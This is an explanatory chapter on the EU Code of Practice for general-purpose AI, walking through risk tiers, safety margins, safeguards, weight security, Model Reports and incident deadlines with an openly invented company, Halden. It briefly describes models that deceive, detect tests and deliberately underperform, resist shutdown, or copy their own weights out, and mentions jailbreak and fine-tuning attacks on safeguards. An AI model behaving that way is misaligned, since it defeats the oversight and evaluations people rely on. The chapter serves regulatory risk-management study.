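A company chooses how much of its scaling policy to publish, but the final Code requires it to give the AI Office its unredacted Framework within five business days of adopting it. The company must also send the AI Office every update, with an explanation of what changed and why. At least once a year, it must check whether it has followed the Framework and record any departures. The public may receive only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

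Because the list is mandatory, signatories can no longer leave out a risk they consider unlikely or inconvenient. In July 2025, Papadatos found in AI Frontiers that no company's policy fully covered all four risks. Anthropic's policy had no section on manipulation and too little on cyber offence, and Meta's omitted loss of control. OpenAI had covered persuasion in 2023 but removed it from its tracked categories in April 2025, three months before the Code required signatories to cover it.

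The Code also requires companies to justify the risks they accept. Papadatos notes that companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. A signatory must now estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and state the conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. The Code sets no fixed limit like the one Papadatos cites from US aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The AI Office therefore has to find fault with a company's reasoning before it can object to the level of risk the company has chosen.

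## Setting risk tiers and deciding what is acceptable

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out numbered measures for assessing a model's possible harms and reaching a decision about the model. The signatory identifies the risks, describes how each could come about, tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with criteria it wrote beforehand. This section uses the example of Halden, a company that has just notified the Commission of a model trained using more than 10^25 FLOP. Halden and all numbers about it are invented.

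### What the Framework contains

Halden needs a Framework well before it has a finished model. It must confirm the Framework, by getting the approvals its own governance rules require, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Providers must notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will cross the threshold, so the four-week deadline will often fall early in training or even before training starts.

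Under Measure 1.1, the Framework describes in general terms how the provider assesses and reduces systemic risk. It must also contain:

- the acceptance criteria, including the systemic risk tiers, and the reasons for them
- the safeguards the provider would need at each tier
- forecasts of when it will have a model in a higher tier
- the points in a model's life at which it will run quick extra tests, and why it chose them
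- who is responsible for managing systemic risk
- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decisions
- how it will update the Framework.

The quick tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standards for evaluations. They are meant to show early that a model needs a closer look. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, suggests running them at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools or more staff get access to it.

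The provider must carry out a full assessment before release. It must repeat the assessment if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. For its most capable models, it must also do so at least every six months, with some exceptions. It can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. At a large company, a board committee would typically oversee the process, the executives who run research and products would manage the risks, a chief risk officer would support and monitor them, and an internal auditor would check the whole arrangement. A company that follows this model is presumed to fulfil the measure, provided the executive who monitors the risks doesn't also run research or products. Otherwise, the person who wants to release a model could also judge whether it is safe enough. The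 European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes this measure as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification and gives providers a detailed checklist for it.

### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

Halden starts with the open search for risks described in the previous section. Halden has to consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and the circumstances in which it is used. Possible sources of risk include an ability to recognise tests, a tendency to resist changes to its goals, access to other software, and a large number of users.

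Whatever the search turns up, Halden must add the four specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to develop or use such weapons, or by making the weapons much more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include goals that differ from what its developers intended, deception, self-replication, and the model creating or improving AI systems on its own.
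- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

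Hacker and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to deal with some of the harms from manipulation. A company that runs both a model and a large platform may therefore have to assess manipulation twice, once under that law and once under the AI Act.

For each risk, Halden then writes scenarios that describe how the harm could happen. Under Measure 2.2, the provider chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both are appropriate. METR gives several examples for cyber offence, including a worm that spreads through critical systems on its own and a coordinated attack on electrical substations that cuts off power for more than a week.

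In one of Halden's scenarios, a criminal group without elite hackers uses the model to break into a hospital network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and encrypt the patient records. To test for this risk, Halden builds a simulated company network and has the model attack it, because a multiple-choice exam on computer security would reveal little about whether a model can carry out such an attack from start to finish.

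### Testing, modelling and estimating

Measure 3.1 requires the provider to gather information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as past incidents, expert opinion and the abilities of other models. Measure 3.2 then requires the provider to evaluate its model with methods that are at least state of the art. The tests must include open-ended exploration, because a fixed set of questions can miss unexpected abilities.

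The result depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Halden's testers must do this at least as skilfully as the attackers in the scenario could. If a criminal group could fine-tune the model, connect it to hacking tools and let it try a hundred times, a single attempt with a plain prompt isn't enough. The testers must also give the model tools similar to those its future users will have, and minimise the chance that it detects the test and deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a model that refuses to attack a network may still be capable of doing so.

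A test score is not yet a risk. Under Measure 3.3, the provider has to model how the ability could lead to harm, and under Measure 3.4 it estimates the harm's probability and severity. For the hospital scenario, Halden could calculate:

Added damage per year = attempts per year × increase in success rate × damage per success

Suppose unskilled groups make 40 serious attempts per year, each success causes €30 million in damage, and a model good at multi-step attacks would raise their success rate from 2% to 5% if it had no safeguards. The added damage is 40 × 0.03 × €30 million, or €36 million per year.

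The Code does not require such numbers. A provider may express its estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or in a matrix that combines probability and impact, such as "unlikely" with "high". *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, recommends numbers where possible and calls cyber offence a good candidate, because security professionals have long experience managing these risks and victims report many attacks. Minor harms will also probably appear before major ones, because AI systems will be able to exploit weak systems before they can break into well-defended ones. The memo expresses more doubt about loss of control, because the possible outcomes vary so much that their severity is hard to estimate.

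Even for cyber offence, Halden's €36 million estimate is no more reliable than its inputs, and the number of attempts is largely a guess. If there were 200 attempts instead of 40, the estimate would be €180 million. But an official who doubts the figure can see which assumption to challenge, which is much harder when a risk is described only as "moderate".

### Three conditions on tiers

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to describe and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, it must define systemic risk tiers that meet three conditions:

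1. The provider defines them in terms of model capabilities. It may add the model's propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
2. They are measurable.
3. They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

A tier defined as "the model is useful to hackers" would fail the second condition, because two testers could easily disagree about whether a model meets it. METR offers a measurable alternative, in which a model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive security problems that would take a median human expert eight hours.

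Under the third condition, a provider whose model reaches the top tier has to define another above it and describe in general terms which safeguards the new tier would require. The provider would then have a plan before training a model that reaches that tier.

For other systemic risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. For example, the danger a chatbot poses to public mental health may depend less on its abilities than on who uses it and for how long. A provider could then set a limit on the rate of harmful conversations. For the four specified risks, the provider must use tiers, even where good ones are hard to write. METR's template has detailed tiers for three of these risks but leaves the definition for harmful manipulation blank.

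The first condition is the most debatable. Caputo and colleagues define tiers by expected harm, so safeguards can move a system into a lower tier. Under the Code, a model trained to refuse malware requests normally stays in its tier because it still has the ability, even though the risk may be much lower. Caputo and colleagues also warn that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do and may miss dangers when its abilities are very uneven. They would use capability tiers only where neither numbers nor scenarios work. The Code's order of preference is roughly the opposite, since tiers must use capabilities and may also include risk estimates.

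*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the related criticism that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds in place of acceptance criteria, which established standards derive from an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable. The Code partly corrects this by also requiring companies to estimate probability and severity and to explain how using the tiers keeps risk acceptable. Capability tiers do have a practical advantage, because Halden can measure how often its model breaks into a test network but can't observe future attacks on hospitals.

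### Halden's four tiers

Halden defines four tiers for cyber offence. The table shows what a model can do in each tier and which safeguards Halden considers necessary before a general release.

| Tier (invented) | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solves fewer than half of a set of single-step exercises, such as exploiting a known flaw in a practice server | Usage policy, basic monitoring |
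| 2 | Solves at least half of the single-step exercises | Training to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring |
| 3 | Succeeds in at least 50% of attempts at a multi-step attack on a simulated company network | Filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks for advanced security work, stronger protection of the weights |
| 4 | Succeeds in at least 50% of attempts at the same attack when skilled defenders are responding | Access only for vetted security teams |

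The new model solves most of the single-step exercises and succeeds in 30% of its attempts at the multi-step attack, which puts it in Tier 2 on the raw score.

However, Halden must apply a safety margin that allows for three possibilities. The source of the risk may change, for instance if the model improves after the test. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because of weak elicitation. Safeguards may fail or be circumvented.

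Halden's testers got less out of the previous model than outside researchers later did, by about 10 percentage points. It adds the same amount for weak elicitation this time. It also plans more training and better tools over the next six months, and expects these to raise the success rate by 15 points:

30% + 10 + 15 = 55%

The result is above 50%, so Halden must treat Tier 3 as reached, although the model failed in 70% of its attempts.

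The Code does not specify how to combine the two allowances, and the method can decide the outcome. Simple addition is the better choice here, because weak elicitation makes a score too low and Halden expects its own upgrades to work. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares, a common way of combining random errors, would give a margin of about 18 points and a total of 48%, which would keep the model in Tier 2. But Halden would have trouble justifying that method, because it suits errors that are independent and equally likely to go in either direction.

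Neither allowance covers chance variation in the test results. If Halden's 30% represents 12 successes in 40 attempts, the true success rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. That uncertainty makes no difference to Halden, which has already crossed the boundary, but a provider with a total of 45% should run more attempts or widen its margin.

### What Halden may do next

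Reaching a tier does not by itself make the risk unacceptable. In Halden's Framework, Tier 3 means the Tier 2 safeguards are no longer enough. Under Measure 4.2, Halden may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It therefore can't release the model with Tier 2 safeguards, and it should not keep training it on poorly protected servers while it works on the filters.

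The most direct option is to add the Tier 3 safeguards and repeat the assessment. Suppose the new filters and identity checks stop 95% of the attacks that Halden's testers attempt. Real attackers will have more time and may find ways around the filters, so Halden assumes the safeguards will stop only 85% of real attacks. If the damage falls in proportion, it drops from €36 million to €5.4 million per year. Halden's Framework also limits added damage in this scenario to €10 million per year, so the risk is acceptable. If Halden had to assume only 70%, the remaining damage would be €10.8 million, and Halden would need more safeguards or a narrower release.

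Halden could instead restrict access, for example by giving the full model only to security firms whose identity it has checked and offering everyone else a version without the tools needed to attack a network. This also counts as a safeguard, and Halden would have to assess whether it is enough.

Halden could also run better tests. If it hires specialists who spend a month on elicitation and get only 32%, it could reasonably reduce the allowance for weak elicitation to 2 points. The total would then be 32% + 2 + 15 = 49%, which would put the model in Tier 2. This would be legitimate, because the margin exists to cover uncertainty and Halden would have reduced that uncertainty. But the specialists might get 40%, which would confirm that the model belongs in Tier 3.

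Halden could also cancel the upgrades. It would still need an allowance for improvements by others, such as customers who connect the model to better software, but this might be 5 points instead of 15, which would bring the total to 45%. If Halden later revived the upgrades, it would have to complete a new full assessment before releasing them.

If none of this makes the risk acceptable, Halden can't release the model. If the model is already on the market, Halden would have to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It also has to act if it can reasonably foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable, so it can't wait for customers to start using the model for attacks.

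### Forecasts and the yearly assessment

In its forecasts of when it will have a model above the highest tier reached so far, the provider may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use estimates made jointly with other providers. It must state its assumptions and uncertainties. In METR's template, the provider gives the dates by which it thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it will have such a model.

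With its new model in Tier 3, Halden must forecast Tier 4. The model succeeds in 5% of attempts against skilled defenders, which is one success for every 19 failures. Suppose this ratio has tripled with each new model, and Halden releases one every six months. A 50% success rate means one success for every failure, so the ratio must grow 19-fold. This takes 2.7 generations, or about 16 months:

6 months × ln(19) / ln(3) ≈ 16 months

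With the same 25-point safety margin, Halden would have to treat Tier 4 as reached when a model scores 25%, which would happen after about 10 months. Hiring security staff and rebuilding servers can easily take most of a year, so if Halden planned around the later date, its safeguards could be six months late.

The forecast is based on very few data points, and the Code contains no penalty for getting it wrong. The AI Office can still use it to see which providers expect to need stronger safeguards soon and ask whether they have started work on them. A provider that repeatedly reaches new tiers earlier than it predicted would also have to explain why its method is still sound.

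Halden must assess the Framework at least every 12 months, counted from the release of the model, and earlier if it has reason to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or that Halden isn't following it. A serious incident with a similar model from another company can be such a reason, and so can a near miss.

Halden assesses adequacy by asking whether its methods suit its current models and those it expects to build or use over the next 12 months. It assesses adherence by listing every time it departed from the Framework and why, and it makes a plan if this is likely to happen again.

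If Halden changes the Framework as a result, the changelog must explain the update and give a version number and date. Measure 1.4, which covers what the AI Office receives, doesn't mention the assessment, so an official may have to request Halden's list of its own departures.

### Models that are similarly safe or safer

Halden later trains a smaller, cheaper model. Testing it as thoroughly as the first would take a lot of work and might reveal little, so Appendix 2 of the Code allows a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Halden's first model meets the criteria for a reference model described in the previous section, because it has gone through the full process and Halden has full information about it.

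The new model must then meet three conditions:

1. Halden doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. Halden may disregard small increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
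3. Halden knows of no other difference, for example in architecture, tools or safeguards, that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk.

The comparison applies to one risk at a time. The small model may be no better at hacking than the large one but have a realistic voice that could make it more persuasive. Halden could then use the exemption for cyber offence but would need the full set of evaluations for harmful manipulation.

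Under the exemption, Halden doesn't need to use outside evaluators or give independent researchers free access to the model. If the exemption covers every identified risk, Halden also doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months. It must still identify the risks, write scenarios and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If the reference model loses its status, for example because it turns out to be more dangerous than Halden thought, Halden has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts it skipped.

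The Code probably prevents small increases in capability from adding up across models. A reference model released after the Code's publication must have completed the full process, and Appendix 2 describes models that used the exemption as having skipped or reduced parts of it. On this reading, an exempt model can't serve as a reference, and Halden would have to compare every later model with the first one. If each model could instead be two points better at network attacks than the last and then serve as the reference for the next, the fifth would be eight points better than the first without any outside evaluation.

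Models released before the Code came out are weaker references because they don't have to be assessed under it. They need only have no known problems, a much lower standard than Halden's first model had to meet. This matters less each year, because fewer new models will score as low as those of early 2025.

### Can providers move their own limits?

Halden chose 50% as the boundary of Tier 3 and €10 million as its limit on damage. It could have chosen 60% and €50 million, and it could change the numbers when a model scores too high. All signatories have this freedom, which is the main objection to the Code's approach. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable levels an important political question, which governments have so far left to the companies.

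CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but argues that they can't freely adjust it before a release because they have to define the criteria in advance. This improves on earlier practice. CSET notes that almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk, so each could decide case by case, when its model was finished and it was under commercial pressure to release it.

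But CSET's argument is a little too strong. Measure 1.3 lets Halden update its Framework "as appropriate", and the text does not stop it from changing the criteria once testing has begun. If its model scored 55%, Halden could move the boundary to 60%, confirm the new version and put the model in Tier 2. The text does not make clear whether the deadline of two weeks before release also applies to updates. If it does, the AI Office would normally have about a week to react before the release, since it must receive a new version within five business days. If the deadline applies only to the first version, Halden could release the model first and send the new criteria a few days later.

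Halden would still have to state in the changelog why it moved the boundary, justify the new one in the Framework, and explain in detail in the Model Report why the risk is acceptable. The model's score of 55% is not a reason to think that a 60% boundary is safe. A legitimate reason might be that the simulated network turned out to be much easier to break into than real ones. Halden would need evidence for this, and an official would probably ask why Halden hadn't noticed before the model failed the test.

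The Code also requires the Framework to be state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the practice that providers generally accept. This duty is quite effective at ruling out poor methods. If other providers test with skilled attackers and custom software, Halden can't rely on a quiz. The duty does less to stop a provider from accepting high risk, because the state of the art doesn't determine how many damaged hospitals are acceptable. An official could compare Halden's limit with other signatories' limits, but each may use different tests and units.

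Such comparisons are possible only because the AI Office has unredacted access to the thresholds, the reasons and the changes, including those that a company removes from its public summary. The AI Office can also ask questions, and it sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The public sees a summary at most. CSET criticises this with good reason, because outside researchers found many of the gaps in earlier company policies by reading them, and they could not do the same with a confidential Framework.

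The AI Office would also need enough staff to read everything closely. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs called for 100 people in the Office's safety unit, in a statement on the Code reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began.

A provider can also loosen its limits in practice without changing any numbers. Suppose a rival releases an unfiltered model as capable as Halden's. Halden might argue that its own release adds almost no risk, whichever tier it is in, because criminals can use the rival's model anyway. Researchers call the added risk "marginal risk". The argument is sometimes correct, since expensive filters achieve little if an equivalent model is free to download. The danger is that every provider makes the same argument about the others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic,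 in which the baseline keeps rising and nobody notices how much the total risk has grown.

The AI Office has begun to limit this argument. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports on a July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code. At the meeting, the AI Office said that providers may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* confirms that the meeting covered systemic risk management. The AI Office's statement is not a binding interpretation of the Act, but signatories can expect the Office to be reluctant to accept the argument.

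Finally, Halden could withdraw from the Code, which the European Commission confirms a signatory may do at any time. Article 55 would still apply, and Halden would have to show by other means that it assesses and reduces systemic risk. Withdrawing just after its model had crossed the boundary Halden had set would be awkward, because the AI Office would already have the Framework with the original 50% boundary.

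The objection is right that companies choose their own limits at first. It is less convincing about how easily they can move them, because a signatory can't do so without leaving a record for the AI Office. Whether this is enough depends on how willing the AI Office is to reject a limit as too high. Because the Code sets no fixed limit, the Office would have to argue that Halden's criteria fail to keep risk acceptable under Article 55, which doesn't define acceptable risk either.

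### How risks add up

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, but it gives no method for getting from the individual decisions to the overall one. METR notes this in its template and lists some possible approaches, such as a ceiling on the yearly probability that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

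Halden might simply declare the overall risk acceptable if every single risk is. This is easy to apply but ignores accumulation. Suppose each of the four specified risks has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and Halden considers 1% acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 3.9%

A provider that accepts 1% for each risk therefore accepts almost 4% overall, and more if it has identified additional risks. It could set a separate limit for the total, say 2%, but would then have to reduce some of the risks further.

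The risks are also unlikely to be independent. A model that can break into networks could use the same skill to copy itself out of the provider's servers, turning a cyber capability into a loss of control. A persuasive model could help a criminal trick an employee into revealing a password. Expected damage is easier to combine, because a provider can add it up across risks even when they depend on each other, as long as it doesn't count the same damage twice. But the provider would need a common unit for stolen data, deaths and distorted elections, and any choice of unit would be controversial.

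The same problem arises within a single risk. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 public benchmarks into the four specified risks and ran them on 18 models. They also reworded the prompts without changing the harmful request and simulated different settings where people might use a model. When they used the worst result instead of the average, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A model that usually refuses to help with an attack may still help if the request is worded a certain way, and an attacker needs only one wording that works. The worst case is therefore often more relevant for misuse, although it can exaggerate the danger if the successful wording produces useless answers. The Code allows either method if it is appropriate and the provider can justify it.

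The chapter also does not require anyone to add up the risks from different providers. If ten companies each accept a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%, even though each Framework may look reasonable on its own. Caputo and colleagues argue that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, so governments need standardised information. The AI Office is best placed to estimate the combined risk because it has the unredacted Frameworks and Model Reports, but the providers' different tiers and units will make this difficult.

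The AI Office could settle some of these questions without rewriting the Code, because the European Commission allows it to issue guidance on the Code's concepts. The AI Office will also review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027.

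## Mitigations, reports and incident notices

Halden, the invented company from the previous section, has a model in Tier 3 for cyber offence and plans to release it with filters and identity checks. Samwald and colleagues tie many of the Code's remaining duties to dates before and after a release, and Halden's work on them starts about ten weeks before.

### Ten weeks before release: the testers

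Halden's model doesn't qualify for the exemption for similarly safe or safer models, so Halden needs outside evaluators for each systemic risk unless it searches early and finds nobody qualified. It opens a public call for 20 business days. It then gives its internal and external testers another 20 business days, since at least that long is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. The search and the tests take eight weeks, and Halden allows two more to study the results and finish its report.

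The testers get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). They also need enough compute to repeat their runs, and engineers to look for software bugs and refusals. If a hacking tool crashes halfway through a test, the score drops even though the model may be able to carry out the attack.

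Appendix 3 also sets a scientific standard. For the simulated hospital network, Halden has to run enough attempts and keep the solutions out of the training data. It should document how the network differs from a real one, and another team using the same code and conditions should get consistent results.

An outside evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on Halden. The Code doesn't explain how this applies to an evaluator that Halden pays. A firm with many clients would probably qualify, while one that gets half its income from Halden would not. Halden may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without their express permission, which makes it harder for Halden to tune the model to their tests.

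### Safeguards under attack

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code's examples are jailbreaking, where a user words a prompt so that the model ignores its safety training, and fine-tuning attacks, where someone retrains the model to remove its refusals. How robust a safeguard has to be depends partly on how the model is released. Halden keeps the weights on its own servers, so users can't switch off its filters. A company that publishes its weights can't rely on filters, because users can run the model without them.

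The Code lists possible safeguards but doesn't make any of them mandatory. They include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering, and giving access to vetted users first.

Appendix 3.3 ties the testing of safeguards to how much the decision to release depends on them. Halden's decision depends on them heavily. Without safeguards, it expects €36 million of added damage per year in the hospital scenario, and its limit is €10 million. The share of attacks that the safeguards must stop is therefore:

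1 − 10/36 ≈ 72%

Halden assumes 85%, which leaves some margin, but a jailbreak that spreads online after the release could eliminate it within days. The testers should therefore spend much of their time attacking the safeguards, and Halden must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective later.

### The Security Goal

Filters don't help if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Commitment 6 therefore requires Halden to write a Security Goal naming the attackers its security must withstand.

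At a minimum, the security goal must cover outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. Such a group is assumed to have several months, up to €1 million to spend on the operation, and major attack infrastructure, but no access to the company at the start. The goal must also cover insider threats, which can include an AI model copying its own weights out of the company.

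The budget of €1 million looks low next to the value of the weights. By the hardware formula used for Llama, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at 50% utilisation. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, training the smallest model above the threshold would cost about €11 million. A thief could spend several times the Code's figure and still save money. The minimum also leaves out states, but the goal must include any "other expected threat actors", taking into account what the model can do. A company with one of the world's best models would struggle to argue that it expects no interest from foreign intelligence services.

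Appendix 4 lists the security measures and the objective of each. Among other things, Halden must:

- keep a register of every device that stores the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and transit as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security
- check at least every six months which people and programs have access
- run background checks on staff who could get access
- run models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) so that they can't copy themselves out.

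Another measure is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that use the weights. If Halden's weights take up 600 gigabytes and it caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second, copying them takes almost a week, and its security team may notice in that time. Halden may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify this to the AI Office.

The duty ends when Halden publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal it. The Code doesn't specify how to compare two models with different strengths. If an open-weight model beats Halden's at mathematics but not at network attacks, theft would still add to the cyber risk, so Halden should keep its security in place.

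### Release day: the Model Report

By the day of release, Halden must give the AI Office its Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and Halden can release the model without waiting for a reply.

The most important part is in Measure 7.2. Halden must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. It can derive two such conditions from its own estimate. One is that the safeguards stop less than 72% of attacks. The other concerns the number of attacks. With safeguards that stop 85%, each serious attempt adds an expected €135,000 of damage:

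3% × €30 million × 15% = €135,000

Halden assumed 40 attempts per year and would reach its €10 million limit at about 74 attempts. Precise conditions like these are more useful than "a significant change in the threat landscape" because Halden and the AI Office can check whether they have been met.

Much of the rest of the report is evidence, including all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let an official see what the model did, and random selection stops Halden from picking flattering ones. Halden must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full ability. The report includes outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication. Halden also describes how it plans to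 develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI to help.

Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the risks more widely. For example, if Halden has found a training method that works well across scattered data centres, the AI Office will want to know, because the method could make future training runs harder to monitor.

Halden may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Halden must then send an interim report without delay, with the justification and the information under Measure 7.5. A company therefore does not have to postpone a launch only because the paperwork is unfinished, but people may use the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the test results behind the justification.

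Under Measure 10.2, the public gets at most a summary of the report, as with the Framework. The summary describes the results and safeguards in general terms, and Halden may remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers. Halden must also keep more detailed model documentation for the AI Office for at least ten years after release.

### The first year on the market

The table gives the main deadlines from release onwards.

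| Deadline | What Halden must do |
|---|---|
| Day of release | Send the Model Report, or an interim report if it uses the 15-day delay |
| 15 business days after release | Send the full report, if delayed |
| 5 business days after confirming an update | Send the updated Model Report |
| At least every 6 months | Send an updated report, if the model is among its most capable |
| 12 months after release at the latest | Assess the Framework |
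| 2 days after learning of the model's involvement | Report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
| 10 days | Report a death |
| 15 days | Report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved | Send an intermediate report |
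| 60 days after the incident is resolved | Send the final report |

Halden has to monitor the model after release, including inside its own products. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

Halden must also give outside evaluators free access, as described in the section on the Code's drafting. Under the Code, Halden may not train on their tests without permission. It also may not sue them or block their accounts for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow Halden's disclosure procedure, but this can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when publication would materially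 increase the risk.

Suppose that three months after release, one of these evaluators finds a jailbreak that gets 40% of attacks past the safeguards, raising the expected damage to €14.4 million. Halden's justification no longer holds, under a condition that Halden itself specified. Halden must repeat the full assessment and update the report within a reasonable time, and should restrict access if it can't fix the filters quickly. If Halden plans a change that would undermine the justification, such as giving the model new tools, it must finish the assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

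The six-monthly update applies even if nothing has gone wrong. Halden can skip it if the model qualifies for the exemption for similarly safe or safer models, if the model hasn't changed since the last report, or if a more capable model will come out in less than a month. A company that releases models quickly may therefore often report on the next model instead of updating the report on the current one.

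### A serious incident in month eight

Eight months after release, criminals use a stolen customer account to attack a hospital group with Halden's model. The hospitals permanently lose the systems that run their emergency departments. If this counts as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, Halden has two days to report it. The two days start when Halden learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, which could be weeks after the attack. The Code does not limit these to business days, so if Halden learns of the involvement on a Friday, it should report by Sunday.

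The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's role, Halden's response, and any action Halden recommends to the authorities. It also notes anything Halden doesn't yet know. The root cause can follow in a later report. Under a recital, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so Halden has one less reason to delay reporting for legal review.

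Halden can describe the chain of events only if it has kept the relevant logs. The Code therefore expects providers to set up tracking before an incident occurs and keep incident documentation for at least five years.

The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches probably applies to stolen model weights even if no one has been hurt. The Code expressly names the theft of weights and calls for an interpretation that serves the management of systemic risk, and a report is most useful before anyone has used the stolen model. A company could make a weak argument that it doesn't have to report a theft until someone gets hurt, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention stolen weights and the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions.

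### Responsibility inside the company

Under Commitment 8, the executives who manage the risks also manage the response to serious incidents. At Halden, these executives are the heads of research and product. The board must make sure everyone responsible for systemic risk has enough staff, money, information and compute. This matters during an incident, when the safety team may need chips that the product team is using for paying customers.

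The Code also calls for a "healthy risk culture". Its suggested signs include anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, yearly notices to staff about the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. Halden can count reports and run surveys, but an official will find it hard to judge from outside whether staff really feel free to object.

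Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", get some relief:

- One board member may oversee systemic risk instead of a committee.
- The board can periodically review the company's risk management itself, for example when it approves the yearly Framework assessment.
- The Model Report may be less detailed, as far as the company's size and capacity make this necessary.
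- The AI Office may help with outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

The security requirements and incident deadlines are the same for small companies as for large ones. This seems right, since a stolen model is equally dangerous whoever trained it. Few companies will benefit from the lighter rules, since small companies can rarely afford to train a model with systemic risk.

### How well do common benchmarks cover the risks?

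Halden's report cannot be more reliable than its tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines whether widely used benchmarks measure the abilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. It covers six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. The largest, MMLU, consists of exam questions from 57 subjects, and the others test common sense, difficult reasoning, social bias, truthfulness and expert knowledge. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers compared the labels of three language models with the experts' labels, and used the model that agreed best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the full set.

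The coverage was very uneven. More than 100,000 questions tested for hallucination (making up false information), and about 56,000 for discriminatory bias. Only 31 were about offensive cyber capabilities, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, and five about autonomy. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research.

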